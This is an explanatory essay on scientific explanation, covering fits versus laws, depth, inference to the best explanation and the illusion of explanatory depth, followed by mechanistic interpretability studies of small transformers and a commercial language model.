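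| Positions available | Force (R²) | Shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With 100 positions, the network seems to fit an ellipse and continue it, as Kepler would have done. It also predicted more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two. Anyone choosing the network that predicted best would therefore have chosen the one that fits a curve, much as the kiosk owner with 25 days of records should leave out humidity.

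Liu and colleagues call the two-position network Newtonian, but it captures less of Newton's theory than the name suggests. Every sun in their simulations had the same mass, so the training data contained nothing about the effect of a heavier one. In this respect the network resembles Galileo's law, with its fixed 4.9. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network of this kind would do better in unfamiliar situations. Their probes show that the activations contain information about the force, but not that the network uses it to make its predictions.

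### What the user of a network understands

Even if a network contains Newton's law, its users may not gain any understanding from it. Beisbart (2025), in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, considers scientists who know how to train and run a network but not what happens inside it. To understand why something happened, they would need a largely correct explanation and good reasons to accept it. They would also need to be able to reason with it, for instance about what would have happened in slightly different circumstances.

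Beisbart reconstructs a network's prediction as an argument. One premise gives the input, such as today's temperature and air pressure around the globe. Another is that tomorrow's weather depends on today's as the network's function f specifies. The forecast follows from these premises. This argument has the form of a covering-law explanation, but nobody can tell whether the premise about f contains a law, a cause or a mechanism. That premise could be an enormous version of Weslake's bare statement. A conventional weather simulation also involves more calculation than anyone can follow, but its programmers built it on the equations of fluid motion, so its users know that it contains explanatory laws.

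Researchers have sometimes extracted a scientific law from a neural network. Pablo Lemos and colleagues (2023) recovered Newton's law of gravitation from a network trained on real planetary orbits, but they had built Newton's second and third laws into its design. Beisbart describes such cases as "explanation in, explanation out". The philosopher Emily Sullivan is more optimistic, and holds that an opaque model can provide understanding if enough evidence connects it to the phenomenon. Beisbart replies that this evidence may only show that the model tracks correlations accurately. A network could use such correlations to predict disease from medical records without giving a doctor any idea why a particular patient is ill.

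Beisbart's conclusion is about what scientists know, so it could change for a given network as they learn more about how it works internally. It also allows for using a network as an instrument. Benedikt Knüsel and Christoph Baumberger ran a statistical model of the Earth's temperature with and without the human influence on the climate, and the model reproduced the observed warming only when they included that influence. This supports the claim that people caused at least part of the warming. Beisbart points out that such a comparison is reliable only if the model has the correlations right and no cause outside the model changes along with the input. Researchers usually need to know a good deal about the correct explanation already to be sure that both conditions hold.

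### When a fit supports interventions

A fit is enough for many decisions. A farmer who brings in the hay because a network forecasts rain does not affect the rain, so it does not matter whether the forecast is based on the laws of the atmosphere or only on reliable correlations. The forecast only has to be accurate under the conditions in which the farmer uses it.

The same reasoning fails when acting on a prediction changes the process that produced the data. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. One program found in the records that patients with asthma had a lower risk of death. They did, because doctors sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that relied on this pattern to send them home would have removed the treatment that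 lowered their risk. A neural network had given the most accurate predictions, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients because they could not tell what similar patterns it had learned.

Hodgkin and Huxley's equations are also fits, but the voltage clamp makes them much safer to use for predicting the effects of interventions. In an ordinary impulse the voltage changes the conductance and the conductance changes the voltage, so recordings of both would not show how much each affects the other. The clamp breaks this loop by letting the experimenter set the voltage, so the fitted rates summarise the results of interventions. Random assignment would do the same for the plant-height regression, because a gardener who tossed a coin to decide which plants to water would not tend to give more water to those in better soil.

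The part of the sodium equation that came from theory lets researchers apply the equation to new conditions without refitting it. E depends on the logarithm of the ratio between the sodium concentrations outside and inside the fibre, so cutting the outside concentration to a tenth should bring E about 55 millivolts closer to the resting voltage. The fitted part gives no such guidance beyond the experiments. Tetrodotoxin, the poison in pufferfish, stops nerve impulses by plugging the sodium channels. A researcher can represent this by setting g to zero, but only after learning from other experiments that the poison blocks the channels rather than, for example, slowing their opening.

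## Whether a deeper explanation is more likely to be true

Before anyone had done those experiments, "tetrodotoxin plugs the sodium channels" was already a deeper explanation of the poison's effect than "tetrodotoxin does something to the membrane". So was "tetrodotoxin slows the opening of the channels", but at most one of these two deeper explanations could be the main reason why nerve impulses stop. Most accounts of depth imply that a deeper hypothesis would explain more if it were true. This is easy to confuse with the claim that its depth is a reason to believe it.

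### Inference to the best explanation

A detective who finds the butler's shoeprints beside a body suspects the butler, because the butler's guilt would explain the prints. The philosopher Gilbert Harman named this kind of reasoning "inference to the best explanation" in 1965. Peter Lipton later made depth central to it, according to Elliott's *Inference to the Best Explanation and the New Size Elitism* (2021). In Lipton's version, the hypothesis that would provide the "deepest understanding" if it were true is also the most likely to be true.

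Lipton chose these words partly because "best" is ambiguous. If the best explanation meant the likeliest one, the rule would tell people to believe whatever is likeliest, which is no help. "Best" also can't mean the most suitable answer for a particular listener. For example, a recent award and the marriage of someone's grandparents are both among the causes of that person's promotion at work. The award is the better cause to mention, but that is no reason to doubt the marriage.

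The rule can also only choose among explanations people have thought of, and the philosopher Bas van Fraassen pointed out that all of these may be bad. Lipton therefore claimed only that the best explanation is more likely to be true than the rivals people have considered.

### Why a mechanism adds no support by itself

For a long time, doctors had strong evidence that aspirin relieves pain but none about how it does so. Woodward uses this case to argue against treating an explanation's depth as evidence that it is true. The hypothesis that aspirin relieves pain through one particular mechanism explains more, if true, than the hypothesis that aspirin relieves pain. But it cannot be more probable, because the second hypothesis is true whenever the first is.

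Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating the probability of a hypothesis H on evidence E, shows what a successful trial of aspirin does for each:

P(H|E) = P(H) × P(E|H) / P(E)

Suppose a doctor starts by giving h₁ a probability of 0.5 and h₂ a probability of 0.05. Both imply that the patients on aspirin will report less pain, so P(E|H) is 1 for each. If the overall probability of that result was 0.55, the trial raises h₁ to 0.91 and h₂ to 0.09. Both have been multiplied by about 1.8, so the mechanism is still only a tenth as probable as the bare claim. Evidence about the mechanism had to come from outside the trial. In 1971 the pharmacologist John Vane found that aspirin stops tissue from making prostaglandins, substances that increase sensitivity to pain.

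Woodward adds that if causal detail were a sign of truth, doctors who knew only that a drug worked should believe the most detailed explanation anyone could invent. People don't treat the usefulness of a prediction as evidence that it is accurate. For example, a test that could predict schizophrenia from a few genes would be very useful, but very many genes contribute to the disease, each with a small effect.

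Defenders of inference to the best explanation can reply that h₁ and h₂ are not rivals, since someone can accept both. Woodward agrees that they should reply this way. But then depth does not help them choose between h₁ and h₂, and it often does not help them choose between real rivals either. For example, two hypotheses that attribute aspirin's effect to different enzymes are equally deep.

The same distinction applies to Mackonis's example of the stolen bicycle, where a motive was supposed to give an additional reason to believe in the theft. A motive does give such a reason if the police learn independently that a neighbour had been trying to get a bicycle. But a motive that someone has merely thought up makes the story deeper without making the theft more probable.

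William Roche and Elliott Sober argue more generally that once people have taken an observation into account, the fact that a hypothesis would explain it adds no further support for the hypothesis. Woodward endorses this conclusion in spirit. Suppose hospital records show that 80 percent of patients with a certain lung cancer smoked. The probability that a new patient with this cancer smoked is then 80 percent, and it stays at 80 percent when the doctor learns that smoking would explain the cancer. However, the example depends on good records. A doctor with only five patients' records could reasonably rely on knowledge of what smoke does to lung cells, but that knowledge is itself evidence about a mechanism, and it came from other experiments.

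### Inference to the only explanation

Woodward's alternative is to find evidence that excludes every explanation but one. Researchers assume that some explanation exists, list the candidates, work out where their predictions differ, and test those predictions. Woodward calls this inference to the only explanation, and thinks it describes many famous cases better than Lipton's rule does. For example, the physicist J. J. Thomson wrote that he could "see no escape" from the conclusion that cathode rays consist of negatively charged particles. He had found that the rays carry negative charge and that electric and magnetic fields deflect them as they would deflect such particles, and he argued from these results rather than from particles being a more satisfying explanation than waves.

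Depth still matters on this view, because it helps researchers decide what to test. After doctors noticed that smokers get more lung cancer, the statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that a gene might cause both the habit and the disease. If smoking causes the cancer, a natural mechanism is that smoke carries harmful substances into the lungs. Heavier smokers should then have more cancer, and filters might reduce the risk. Fisher's hypothesis gives no reason to expect either result unless someone adds variants of the gene that make people smoke more, or prefer filters, and that also change their risk of cancer by the right amount. Adding the mechanism made the smoking hypothesis less probable at first, because there were now more ways for the hypothesis to be wrong, but it also showed researchers where to look for evidence.

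Elimination fails if the true explanation is not among the candidates. Woodward replies that scientists can often exclude whole families of rivals at once, including some that nobody has thought of. Physicists describe many possible theories of gravity by a small set of measurable numbers, so one precise measurement can exclude every theory that implies a different value. Randomly assigning patients to a drug or a placebo makes it unlikely that a hidden common cause accounts for the difference in recovery. But this reply is more convincing for shallow explanations than for deep ones. A randomised trial can exclude nearly every rival to the claim that the drug works and still leave open almost every account of how the drug works.

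### Virtues that do not measure explanation

Elliott gives a different argument against the link between good explanations and probable ones, using four cases in which virtues such as simplicity do not show how well a hypothesis would explain the evidence if it were true. Philosophers usually rank explanations by these virtues and assume that they do show this.

| Virtue | Evidence | Hypothesis with the virtue | Rival without it |
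|---|---|---|---|
| Prior plausibility | People can see stars millions of light years away | The universe is about 13.8 billion years old and light has a constant speed | The universe is under 10,000 years old and light used to be much faster |
| Not being ad hoc | Uri Geller, who claimed psychic powers, failed to show any on television in 1973 | Geller has no such powers | Geller has them but was having an off night |
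| Simplicity | A friend arrives without the drinks she had promised | The shop had run out | The shop had run out, and she had also forgotten her wallet |
| Unification | All the boxers in a park have short tails | All were born with long tails that someone cropped | Some had their tails cropped and others were born with short ones |

If Geller really had psychic powers and an off night, that would explain the failure well. The other rivals in the right-hand column would also be good explanations if they were true. Yet Elliott thinks people should be more confident in the hypotheses with the virtues. Elliott concludes that philosophers should keep using the virtues to choose theories but stop asking how well each theory would explain if true, and suggests calling the method "inference to the best theory".

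The drinks example is weaker than it looks. Elliott stipulates that the two hypotheses are equally plausible beforehand, and both imply that the friend arrives without drinks, so by Bayes' theorem they are equally probable afterwards. Most people would favour the simpler story because friends seldom forget their wallets, not because it is simpler. Woodward also doubts that simplicity is evidence of truth. Suppose coffee drinkers get more lung cancer than other people. "Coffee causes lung cancer" has one causal link, whereas "smokers drink more coffee, and smoking causes lung cancer" has two links and an extra variable. No epidemiologist would prefer the coffee hypothesis for that reason.

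None of Elliott's four cases varies depth, which works in almost the opposite way to the virtues in the table. A hypothesis that includes a true mechanism explains more than one that leaves it out, so depth, unlike simplicity, measures explanatory quality. But a hypothesis usually gains depth by adding claims, and each added claim can be false.

### Bayesian defences

The best argument for inference to the best explanation is that evidence never excludes every possible rival. The contrived law of free fall that matches Galileo's at 100 and 50 metres fails at 75, but anyone can write another that matches at all three heights and fails at 60. Physicists ignore such formulas without testing them, so something other than the measurements must make them improbable from the start. Jonathan Weisberg proposes that explanatory considerations help set these starting probabilities. Lipton, Samir Okasha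 and Finnur Dellsén instead treat explanatory judgement as a rule of thumb. Hardly anyone can calculate a scientific theory's probability, but on their view people can approximate it by judging how well the theory explains the evidence.

Woodward accepts one connection of this kind. He thinks a finely tuned hypothesis is a worse explanation and often less well supported. A hypothesis is finely tuned if it fits the evidence only when its constants or starting conditions have very particular values that we have no independent reason to expect. The contrived law is an example, because the numbers 100 and 50 are in it only to match the drops someone has already made.

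Woodward takes an example from Clark Glymour. Seen from the Earth, Mars sometimes appears to move backwards, always around when it is opposite the sun. In 79 years this happens 37 times, while Mars goes round the sky 42 times, and 37 + 42 = 79. The same relation holds for Jupiter over 71 years (65 + 6 = 71) and for Saturn over 59 years (57 + 2 = 59). In Ptolemy's system each planet moves on a small circle whose centre travels around the Earth, and the speeds of the two motions have to be set separately to match these figures. In Copernicus's system the equality has to hold, because Mars appears to move backwards whenever the Earth overtakes it. The Earth goes round the sun 79 times while Mars goes round 42 times, so the Earth overtakes Mars 79 − 42 = 37 times.

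Bayes' theorem can quantify this advantage. Suppose Ptolemy's system allowed 100 equally likely speeds for each planet's small circle, only one of which gave the right sum. The probability that all three planets would fit would then be 1 in 100³, or one in a million, whereas under Copernicus's system it would be 1. If the two systems were equally probable before, Copernicus's would now be a million times more probable. Leah Henderson has used this kind of reasoning to argue that Bayesian calculations favour good explanations automatically. The weak point is the assumption of 100 equally likely speeds, since nobody knows how to assign such probabilities to possible solar systems. Woodward thinks the formal argument holds only in special conditions, such as noisy data from a stable source.

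Tuning also does not always count against an explanation. The gravitational explanation of the tides needs particular values for the moon's mass and distance, and nobody objects to that. Woodward has no general account of when tuning is a problem, but it probably matters here that astronomers can measure both values without observing the tides.

Whether an explanation's depth is evidence that it is true therefore depends on what depth means. Azhar and Loeb call an explanation deeper if it works for a wider range of parameter values, and depth in that sense can make a hypothesis more probable. Copernicus's advantage was of this kind, and it involved no mechanism, since his system contained no forces. Describing more levels of mechanism or answering more what-if questions does not raise a hypothesis's probability in the same way.

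### Irrelevant details from a lower level

If people use how good an explanation seems as a rule of thumb for how probable it is, it matters how reliably they judge explanations. The psychologist Deena Weisberg and colleagues tested this in 2008 with 18 findings from psychology. One was the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view. The bad one was that they make more mistakes when judging what others know, which only repeats the finding. Some participants also read that brain scans had linked the effect to circuits in the frontal lobe, which doesn't explain it.

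In the study, 81 novices, 22 students on a neuroscience course and 48 experts rated the explanations from −3 to 3. All three groups preferred the good explanations to the bad ones. Adding brain information raised the novices' and students' ratings of the bad explanations, but not the experts'. The experts rated the good explanations lower when they included brain information.

People may be responding to lower-level detail in general, not only to mentions of the brain. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor, in *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, added details from the next science down to explanations in six fields, such as chemistry for biology and physics for chemistry. Experts had confirmed that these details explained nothing further. Across 259 participants, the average rating was 1.26 with the details and 1.04 without them. When each field was analysed separately, the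 difference was statistically significant only in psychology. Ratings were also higher with the details in physics, chemistry, biology and neuroscience, though these differences were less certain. They were lower in social science, where the details came from psychology.

At least one of the additions was more relevant than intended. Male anole lizards bob their heads at other males as a sign of aggression, but the bad explanation was only that they were looking for mates. The added sentence linked aggressive behaviour to high testosterone. A reader could have picked up the correct explanation from the word "aggressive" without caring about hormones.

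*Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) reports a different pattern in ratings of explanations of the curse of knowledge, collected from 887 students in Göttingen over 15 years. The table compares the students' average ratings with those of the 2008 novices and the 147 online workers in Hopkins and colleagues' sample.

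| Participants | Scale | Good, plain | Good, with extra details | Bad, plain | Bad, with extra details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices, 2008 | −3 to 3 | 0.86 | 0.90 | −0.73 | 0.16 |
| Online workers | −3 to 3 | 1.71 | 1.80 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Göttingen students | −2 to 2 | 0.83 | 0.28 | −0.04 | 0.07 |

In the Göttingen study, adding brain information mainly lowered ratings of the good explanation. But that study used only one finding, and ratings varied greatly between findings. In a preregistered online study with 430 participants and all 18 findings, Väth and colleagues found the original effect among people with less expertise, but did not confirm that brain information helps bad explanations more than good ones. Even some neuroscientists with years of experience gave 2 or 3 points to explanations that merely repeated the result.

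Other attempts to replicate the effect have also had mixed results. Michael and colleagues (2013) combined an earlier experiment with ten of their own and found that a brain picture had little or no influence on whether people agreed with an article. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, found that people prefer longer explanations, but that brain information raised ratings separately from length.

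Bennett and McLaughlin (2023), in *Neuroscience Explanations Really Do Satisfy (NERDS)*, pooled 60 experiments with 13,088 participants. On average, irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings by a quarter of a standard deviation (g = 0.25, 95 percent confidence interval 0.18 to 0.31). The true average may be smaller, because they found signs that studies without an effect were less likely to be published. Results varied so much that the effect in a new experiment could plausibly be anywhere from −0.22 to 0.72. The effect was stronger when people rated their own satisfaction or understanding than when they judged how convincing something was or acted as jurors.

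Participants in Hopkins and colleagues' study rated good explanations 1.2 points higher than bad ones, over five times the effect of the lower-level details, so their judgement had some value. But if an explanation feels deeper to a reader because it mentions hormones or brain circuits, that feeling is no evidence of whether it is true.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

People also misjudge how deeply they understand things. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure that the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil used in 2002. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood how 48 things work, such as a zip and a can opener. They then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell after they had tried to explain.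 Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. People overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or how to cook pasta.

Later researchers also found the illusion in children and experts, but its cause is less clear. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts interact. Someone who asks how a wireless speaker works usually wants to know which button to press, not how short-range radio works. Meyers and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, report that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion, so part of the fall in the ratings may be a general loss of confidence rather than the discovery of a particular gap. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that scientists,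 too, can feel they understand something when they don't.

What-if questions are a better test than this feeling. A zip's slider contains a wedge that separates the teeth on the way down and a narrowing channel that presses them together on the way up. Someone who understands this can work out that a worn, widened slider will leave the zip open behind it, and that squeezing the slider with pliers may repair it. A person who only feels familiar with zips probably couldn't work this out. The answers can be checked by trying the repair on a broken zip.

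Correct answers of this kind can make a deep explanation probable even if it started out improbable. Suppose an explanation has a 1 percent probability of being true and then answers ten what-if questions correctly. If it were false, it would have had an independent 50 percent chance of getting each answer right, and so a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right. By Bayes' theorem, its probability rises to about 91 percent. The same ten answers would support a rival that also gave them just as strongly, whatever its depth, so only a question on which the two disagree can favour one over the other.

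## Explaining a trained network from its parts

The philosophers Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook argue in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) that AI researchers should study trained neural networks much as biologists study organisms, taking advantage of how easy it is to intervene on a network. Most methods for explaining AI systems deal with one decision or one question at a time, such as which entries on a loan application lowered its score the most. Kästner and Crook think that these answers don't show how the whole system works, and that people need to know this to judge whether it is safe.

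In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Marcin Rabiza describes how researchers could explain a trained network from its parts. They would divide the network into candidate parts, find out what each part does, and check whether the parts together would produce the behaviour. The most complete results so far come from very small networks.

### Addition on a circle

In addition modulo 113, one subtracts 113 from any total of 113 or more, so 60 + 80 = 27. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon memorised those pairs but did badly on the rest. Its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100 percent only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

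Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network places the numbers on a circle and adds them by adding angles. The number a has the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The whole number k, called the frequency, is how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 wind round the circle. The network's first layer turns each number into a list of activations that contains cos(wa) and sin(wa), the two coordinates of its point on the circle. Later layers combine the points for a and b according to two identities from school trigonometry:

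cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

The last step gives a score to every possible answer c, using a third identity:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc)

This cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the right answer. But with a single frequency, some wrong answers give values very close to 1, so the network adds up the cosines for five frequencies. The table shows them for 60 + 80, weighted equally, although the real network weights them somewhat differently.

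| Answer c | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 (right) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 28 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

For k = 14 alone, the wrong answer 35 scores 0.998, almost the same as the right answer, 27. The five waves peak together only at 27.

Some of the evidence for this account consists of fits. Nanda and colleagues fitted a weighted sum of the five cosines to the network's scores, and the sum accounted for 95 percent of the variation. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with a single frequency accounted for more than 85 percent of the variation in the neuron's activation. These results show that the numbers inside the network look like cosines, but the network might not depend on the cosines.

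To test that, Nanda and colleagues used ablation, which means removing part of a computation to see what changes. They measured the network's error by its loss, which falls as the network gives the right answer more probability. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably. Removing everything except the five lowered it by 70 percent. They also deleted the ten directions in the neurons' activations that carry the five cosines and five sines. This raised the loss from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 (the natural logarithm of 113) for a network that gives all 113 answers equal probability.

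### What the mechanism adds to a table of answers

A table with 12,769 rows could list every answer the network gives, and the expression "a + b modulo 113" gives the same answers in a few symbols. Someone who only wants to know what the network will answer to 60 + 80 doesn't need to know about the cosines. The table and the mechanism give the same answer for every intervention on a and b. But the mechanism also has variables for the parts in between, so we can use it to work out what would happen if someone deleted frequency 14. The network's full trace contains this information too, but spread across many separate multiplications.

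The mechanism also helped to explain the sudden improvement during training. Nanda and colleagues took copies of the network from different stages and calculated the loss when they kept only the five frequencies, and the loss on the training pairs when they removed those five.

| Passes through the data | What the measures showed |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | The network memorised the training pairs and did not use the five frequencies |
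| 1,400 to 9,400 | It relied on the five frequencies more and more, while its accuracy on new pairs stayed low |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorised answers faded, and accuracy on new pairs jumped |

The network's answers after 5,000 passes would have given little sign that it was learning to add. The measures show that the circular method had been growing for thousands of passes. The jump came once weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights during training, had removed the memorised answers. Without weight decay or something similar, the network never learned to generalise.

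This explains grokking more deeply than a curve fitted to the network's accuracy does, but Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would happen. The measures use the frequencies of the finished network, so nobody can calculate them until training is over.

### Different routes to the same answers

Networks that give identical answers may calculate them differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on addition modulo 59. Some had ordinary attention, the part of a transformer that moves information from one position in the text to another, and others had attention fixed at a constant value. Both kinds reached perfect accuracy, and both represented the numbers as points on circles. Zhong and colleagues gave the name "Clock" to the method that Nanda and colleagues had described. They found that the networks with constant attention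 used a different method, which they called the "Pizza".

An ordinary clock face can illustrate the Pizza. The pairs 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 10 and 6 all add up to 4 o'clock. The midpoint of each pair lies on the straight line that runs from 2 to 8 through the centre. Every other sum has its own line, so a network can average the two points and check which line, or which thin slice around it, the midpoint falls in. The two methods give slightly different scores to a candidate answer c:

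Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the Pizza algorithm is small when a and b are nearly opposite each other. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the two pairs have different sums. A Pizza network needs several circles to make up for this. When Zhong and colleagues left one such network with a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8 percent. With three circles, it was 91.4 percent.

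"The Clock and the Pizza" uses the extra factor to tell the methods apart. The score of the right answer should depend on the distance between a and b in a Pizza network but not in a Clock network. A measure of this dependence, from 0 (complete) to 1 (none), was 0.17 for the network with constant attention and 0.85 for the ordinary one. Both networks answer every question correctly, so comparing their answers could not have revealed the difference.

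Later researchers disagree about how to interpret the difference. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded the same two networks and examined the inputs to their neurons, grouped by frequency. In both networks the points formed a disc, as they should if the network simply adds the two positions. They found the same in hundreds of other trained networks and concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice.

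If they are right, the middle of Nanda and colleagues' account needs correcting, because their network also had ordinary attention. The parts about the circles and the final scores would still hold. The ablations can't settle this, because both methods depend on the same few frequencies, and removing a frequency would damage either kind of network. But if the two networks work in the same way, the gap between 0.17 and 0.85 still needs an explanation.

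Whether two networks run the same algorithm also depends on how much detail the description includes. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes Clocks and Pizzas as versions of one method, in which each frequency narrows the answer to a group of candidates and only the right answer is in every group. The method resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, if a whole number from 0 to 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. This description is more abstract in Weslake's sense because it covers both kinds of network, but it can't be used to predict that a Pizza with one circle will fail on opposite numbers.

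The choice of variables can determine whether a network seems to have an intelligible mechanism. Researchers used the tools that had worked for modular addition to study multiplication modulo a prime, and found a jumble of all frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the jumble came from the tools. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, so one can multiply by adding exponents: 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, and their product is 3⁵, which is 5. When the numbers are ordered by exponent, only a few frequencies remain, and the network turns out to multiply by adding on a circle. Franklin-Hall's complaint that nothing tells researchers which variables to choose partly applies here, but a better choice revealed a simple pattern that anyone can check.

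### Counting characters in a commercial language model

Nobody could write out a full table of a language model's answers, so a mechanism has more to add there. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first released October 2025) investigates how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width.

People can see when a line is full, but the model receives only a list of code numbers for words and pieces of words. In one test, lines had at most 50 characters, and the last line had reached 42 when the next word in the sentence was "aluminum". The word would not fit, and the model predicted a line break. When the next word was "tin" instead, the model wrote it.

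Gurnee and colleagues found that the calculation has roughly these steps:

1. Several attention heads, the separate units that make up the attention, add up the lengths of the words since the last line break.
2. Other heads compare this count with the width of earlier lines to estimate how many characters remain.
3. Near the output, the model compares the remaining space with the length of the likely next word. If the word is too long, the probability of a line break rises.

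A close fit can mislead, as with the character count. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisted curve that needs about six dimensions. Yet a linear formula fitted to the activations predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, which alone would suggest that the model stores the count as a position along a line.

In the second step, the heads rotate the curve for the count until each point matches the point for a slightly larger line width, which gives a strong signal when the line is nearly full. If the model stored both quantities along straight lines, the same operation would only multiply them, and the product would keep growing instead of peaking near the limit. Each head is most sensitive at a different distance from the edge, so the model needs several heads to estimate the remaining space accurately.

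Interventions supported this account. Erasing the six dimensions strongly affected the model's predictions only where a line break came next. Replacing the activations for a count of 42 characters with the average activations for other counts changed whether the model broke the line.

Gurnee and colleagues also used the mechanism to make a prediction that no one would have guessed from the model's ordinary behaviour. The counting heads normally attend to the previous line break, but in computer code that lists changes to a file they sometimes attend to the characters "@@" instead. The researchers therefore inserted "@@" into the text about aluminum without changing the length of the line. The new characters partly diverted the heads, and the model no longer predicted the line break reliably. Most of 180 other character pairs had only a moderate effect, and the few with larger effects were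 mostly symbols from computer code. In general, the more a pair diverted the heads, the more it disrupted the prediction.

This explanation is much less complete than the one for addition. Gurnee and colleagues did not study how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines or handles long words that it writes in pieces. On real text, their geometric rule for the final step ranked a true line break above another position 91 percent of the time, so it leaves something out. They had made little progress when they began by fitting formulas for quantities they expected to find. Starting from a dictionary of features helped, even though the features split the curve into ten overlapping pieces that the researchers had to reassemble.

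### Two accounts of the same network

The dispute about Clocks and Pizzas is partly about whether different networks work differently. In another case, researchers gave two inconsistent explanations of the same kind of network trained on the same task. The task is to combine permutations, which are ways of rearranging objects. In a common version, described in *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026), there are five objects, which have 120 permutations. The network is given a pair of permutations and has to predict the single permutation that has the same effect as applying both in succession. For testing, researchers hold back 60 percent of the pairs, or 8,640. These are new combinations of permutations the network has already seen, so it can get them right only by learning the rule.

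Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network represents permutations as matrices and multiplies them. Each matrix is a grid of numbers that describes a rotation or reflection, so this extends the idea of adding angles on a circle. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, concluded that the network sorts permutations into sets called cosets, such as the set of all permutations that move the first object to third place.

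In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found a structure that both earlier teams had overlooked. It is easiest to picture for four objects, which correspond to the corners of a tetrahedron (a pyramid with four triangular faces). Each permutation of the objects corresponds to a rotation or reflection that rearranges the corners. The matrices describe these movements, and the permutations that take one particular corner to another form a coset, so both earlier accounts had described part of the same structure.

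The new account also shows why the right answer wins. Let x and y be the two given permutations and z a candidate answer. The network's score for z is approximately a sum of terms of this form:

score(z) = −Σ weight(b, b′) × (b · gb′), where g = x⁻¹zy⁻¹

Here b and b′ range over the corners, written as unit vectors from the centre. The product b · gb′ is 1 if g moves corner b′ to b, and −1/3 otherwise. The weights are never negative, and they are zero when b and b′ are the same corner. If z is right, undoing x and y leaves nothing out of place, so g moves no corner. Every term with nonzero weight then has the product −1/3, and the score is as high as it can be. If z is wrong, g moves at least one corner onto another where the pair has nonzero weight. The product for that pair rises to 1, which lowers the score.

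### Explanations as compact proofs

Wu and colleagues wanted a better test of their explanation than whether it sounded convincing, so they turned it into a compact proof, which guarantees that the network gets at least a certain share of the answers right. A program calculates this minimum share from the weights and the proposed explanation, and it must be designed never to overstate the accuracy, even if the explanation is wrong. Running the network on every pair would give the exact share without any explanation, but that takes a long time, and a good explanation should allow a faster calculation of the minimum.

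The program first builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. It then calculates how far the right answer leads the others in the ideal network, and how much the real network's scores could differ from the ideal ones. If the right answer leads by 5 points and no score can be off by more than 1, it must still lead by at least 3 points in the real network. The ideal network's score depends only on g. This symmetry makes the lead the same for every pair of permutations, so the program has to calculate it only once.

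For five objects, the program was three times as fast as running every pair, and it guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 percent for 45 percent of the networks that Wu and colleagues had trained. They could not obtain any useful guarantee from the two earlier explanations alone. This is good evidence that the new explanation is more complete. The evidence is weaker for the other 55 percent of the networks, where a low guarantee could mean that the explanation is wrong, or that it is right but the real weights are too irregular for the program's estimates.

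### Scoring explanations

The conflict over permutations led Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, to propose a general way of comparing explanations of networks. They first require any mechanistic explanation to concern the network itself, refer to things that really exist inside it, make predictions that could turn out false, and give a step-by-step causal chain. They then compare the explanations that meet these conditions using a list of virtues, most of which have formulas. In these formulas, E is the explanation, x is the set of observations, and xᵢ is one of them.

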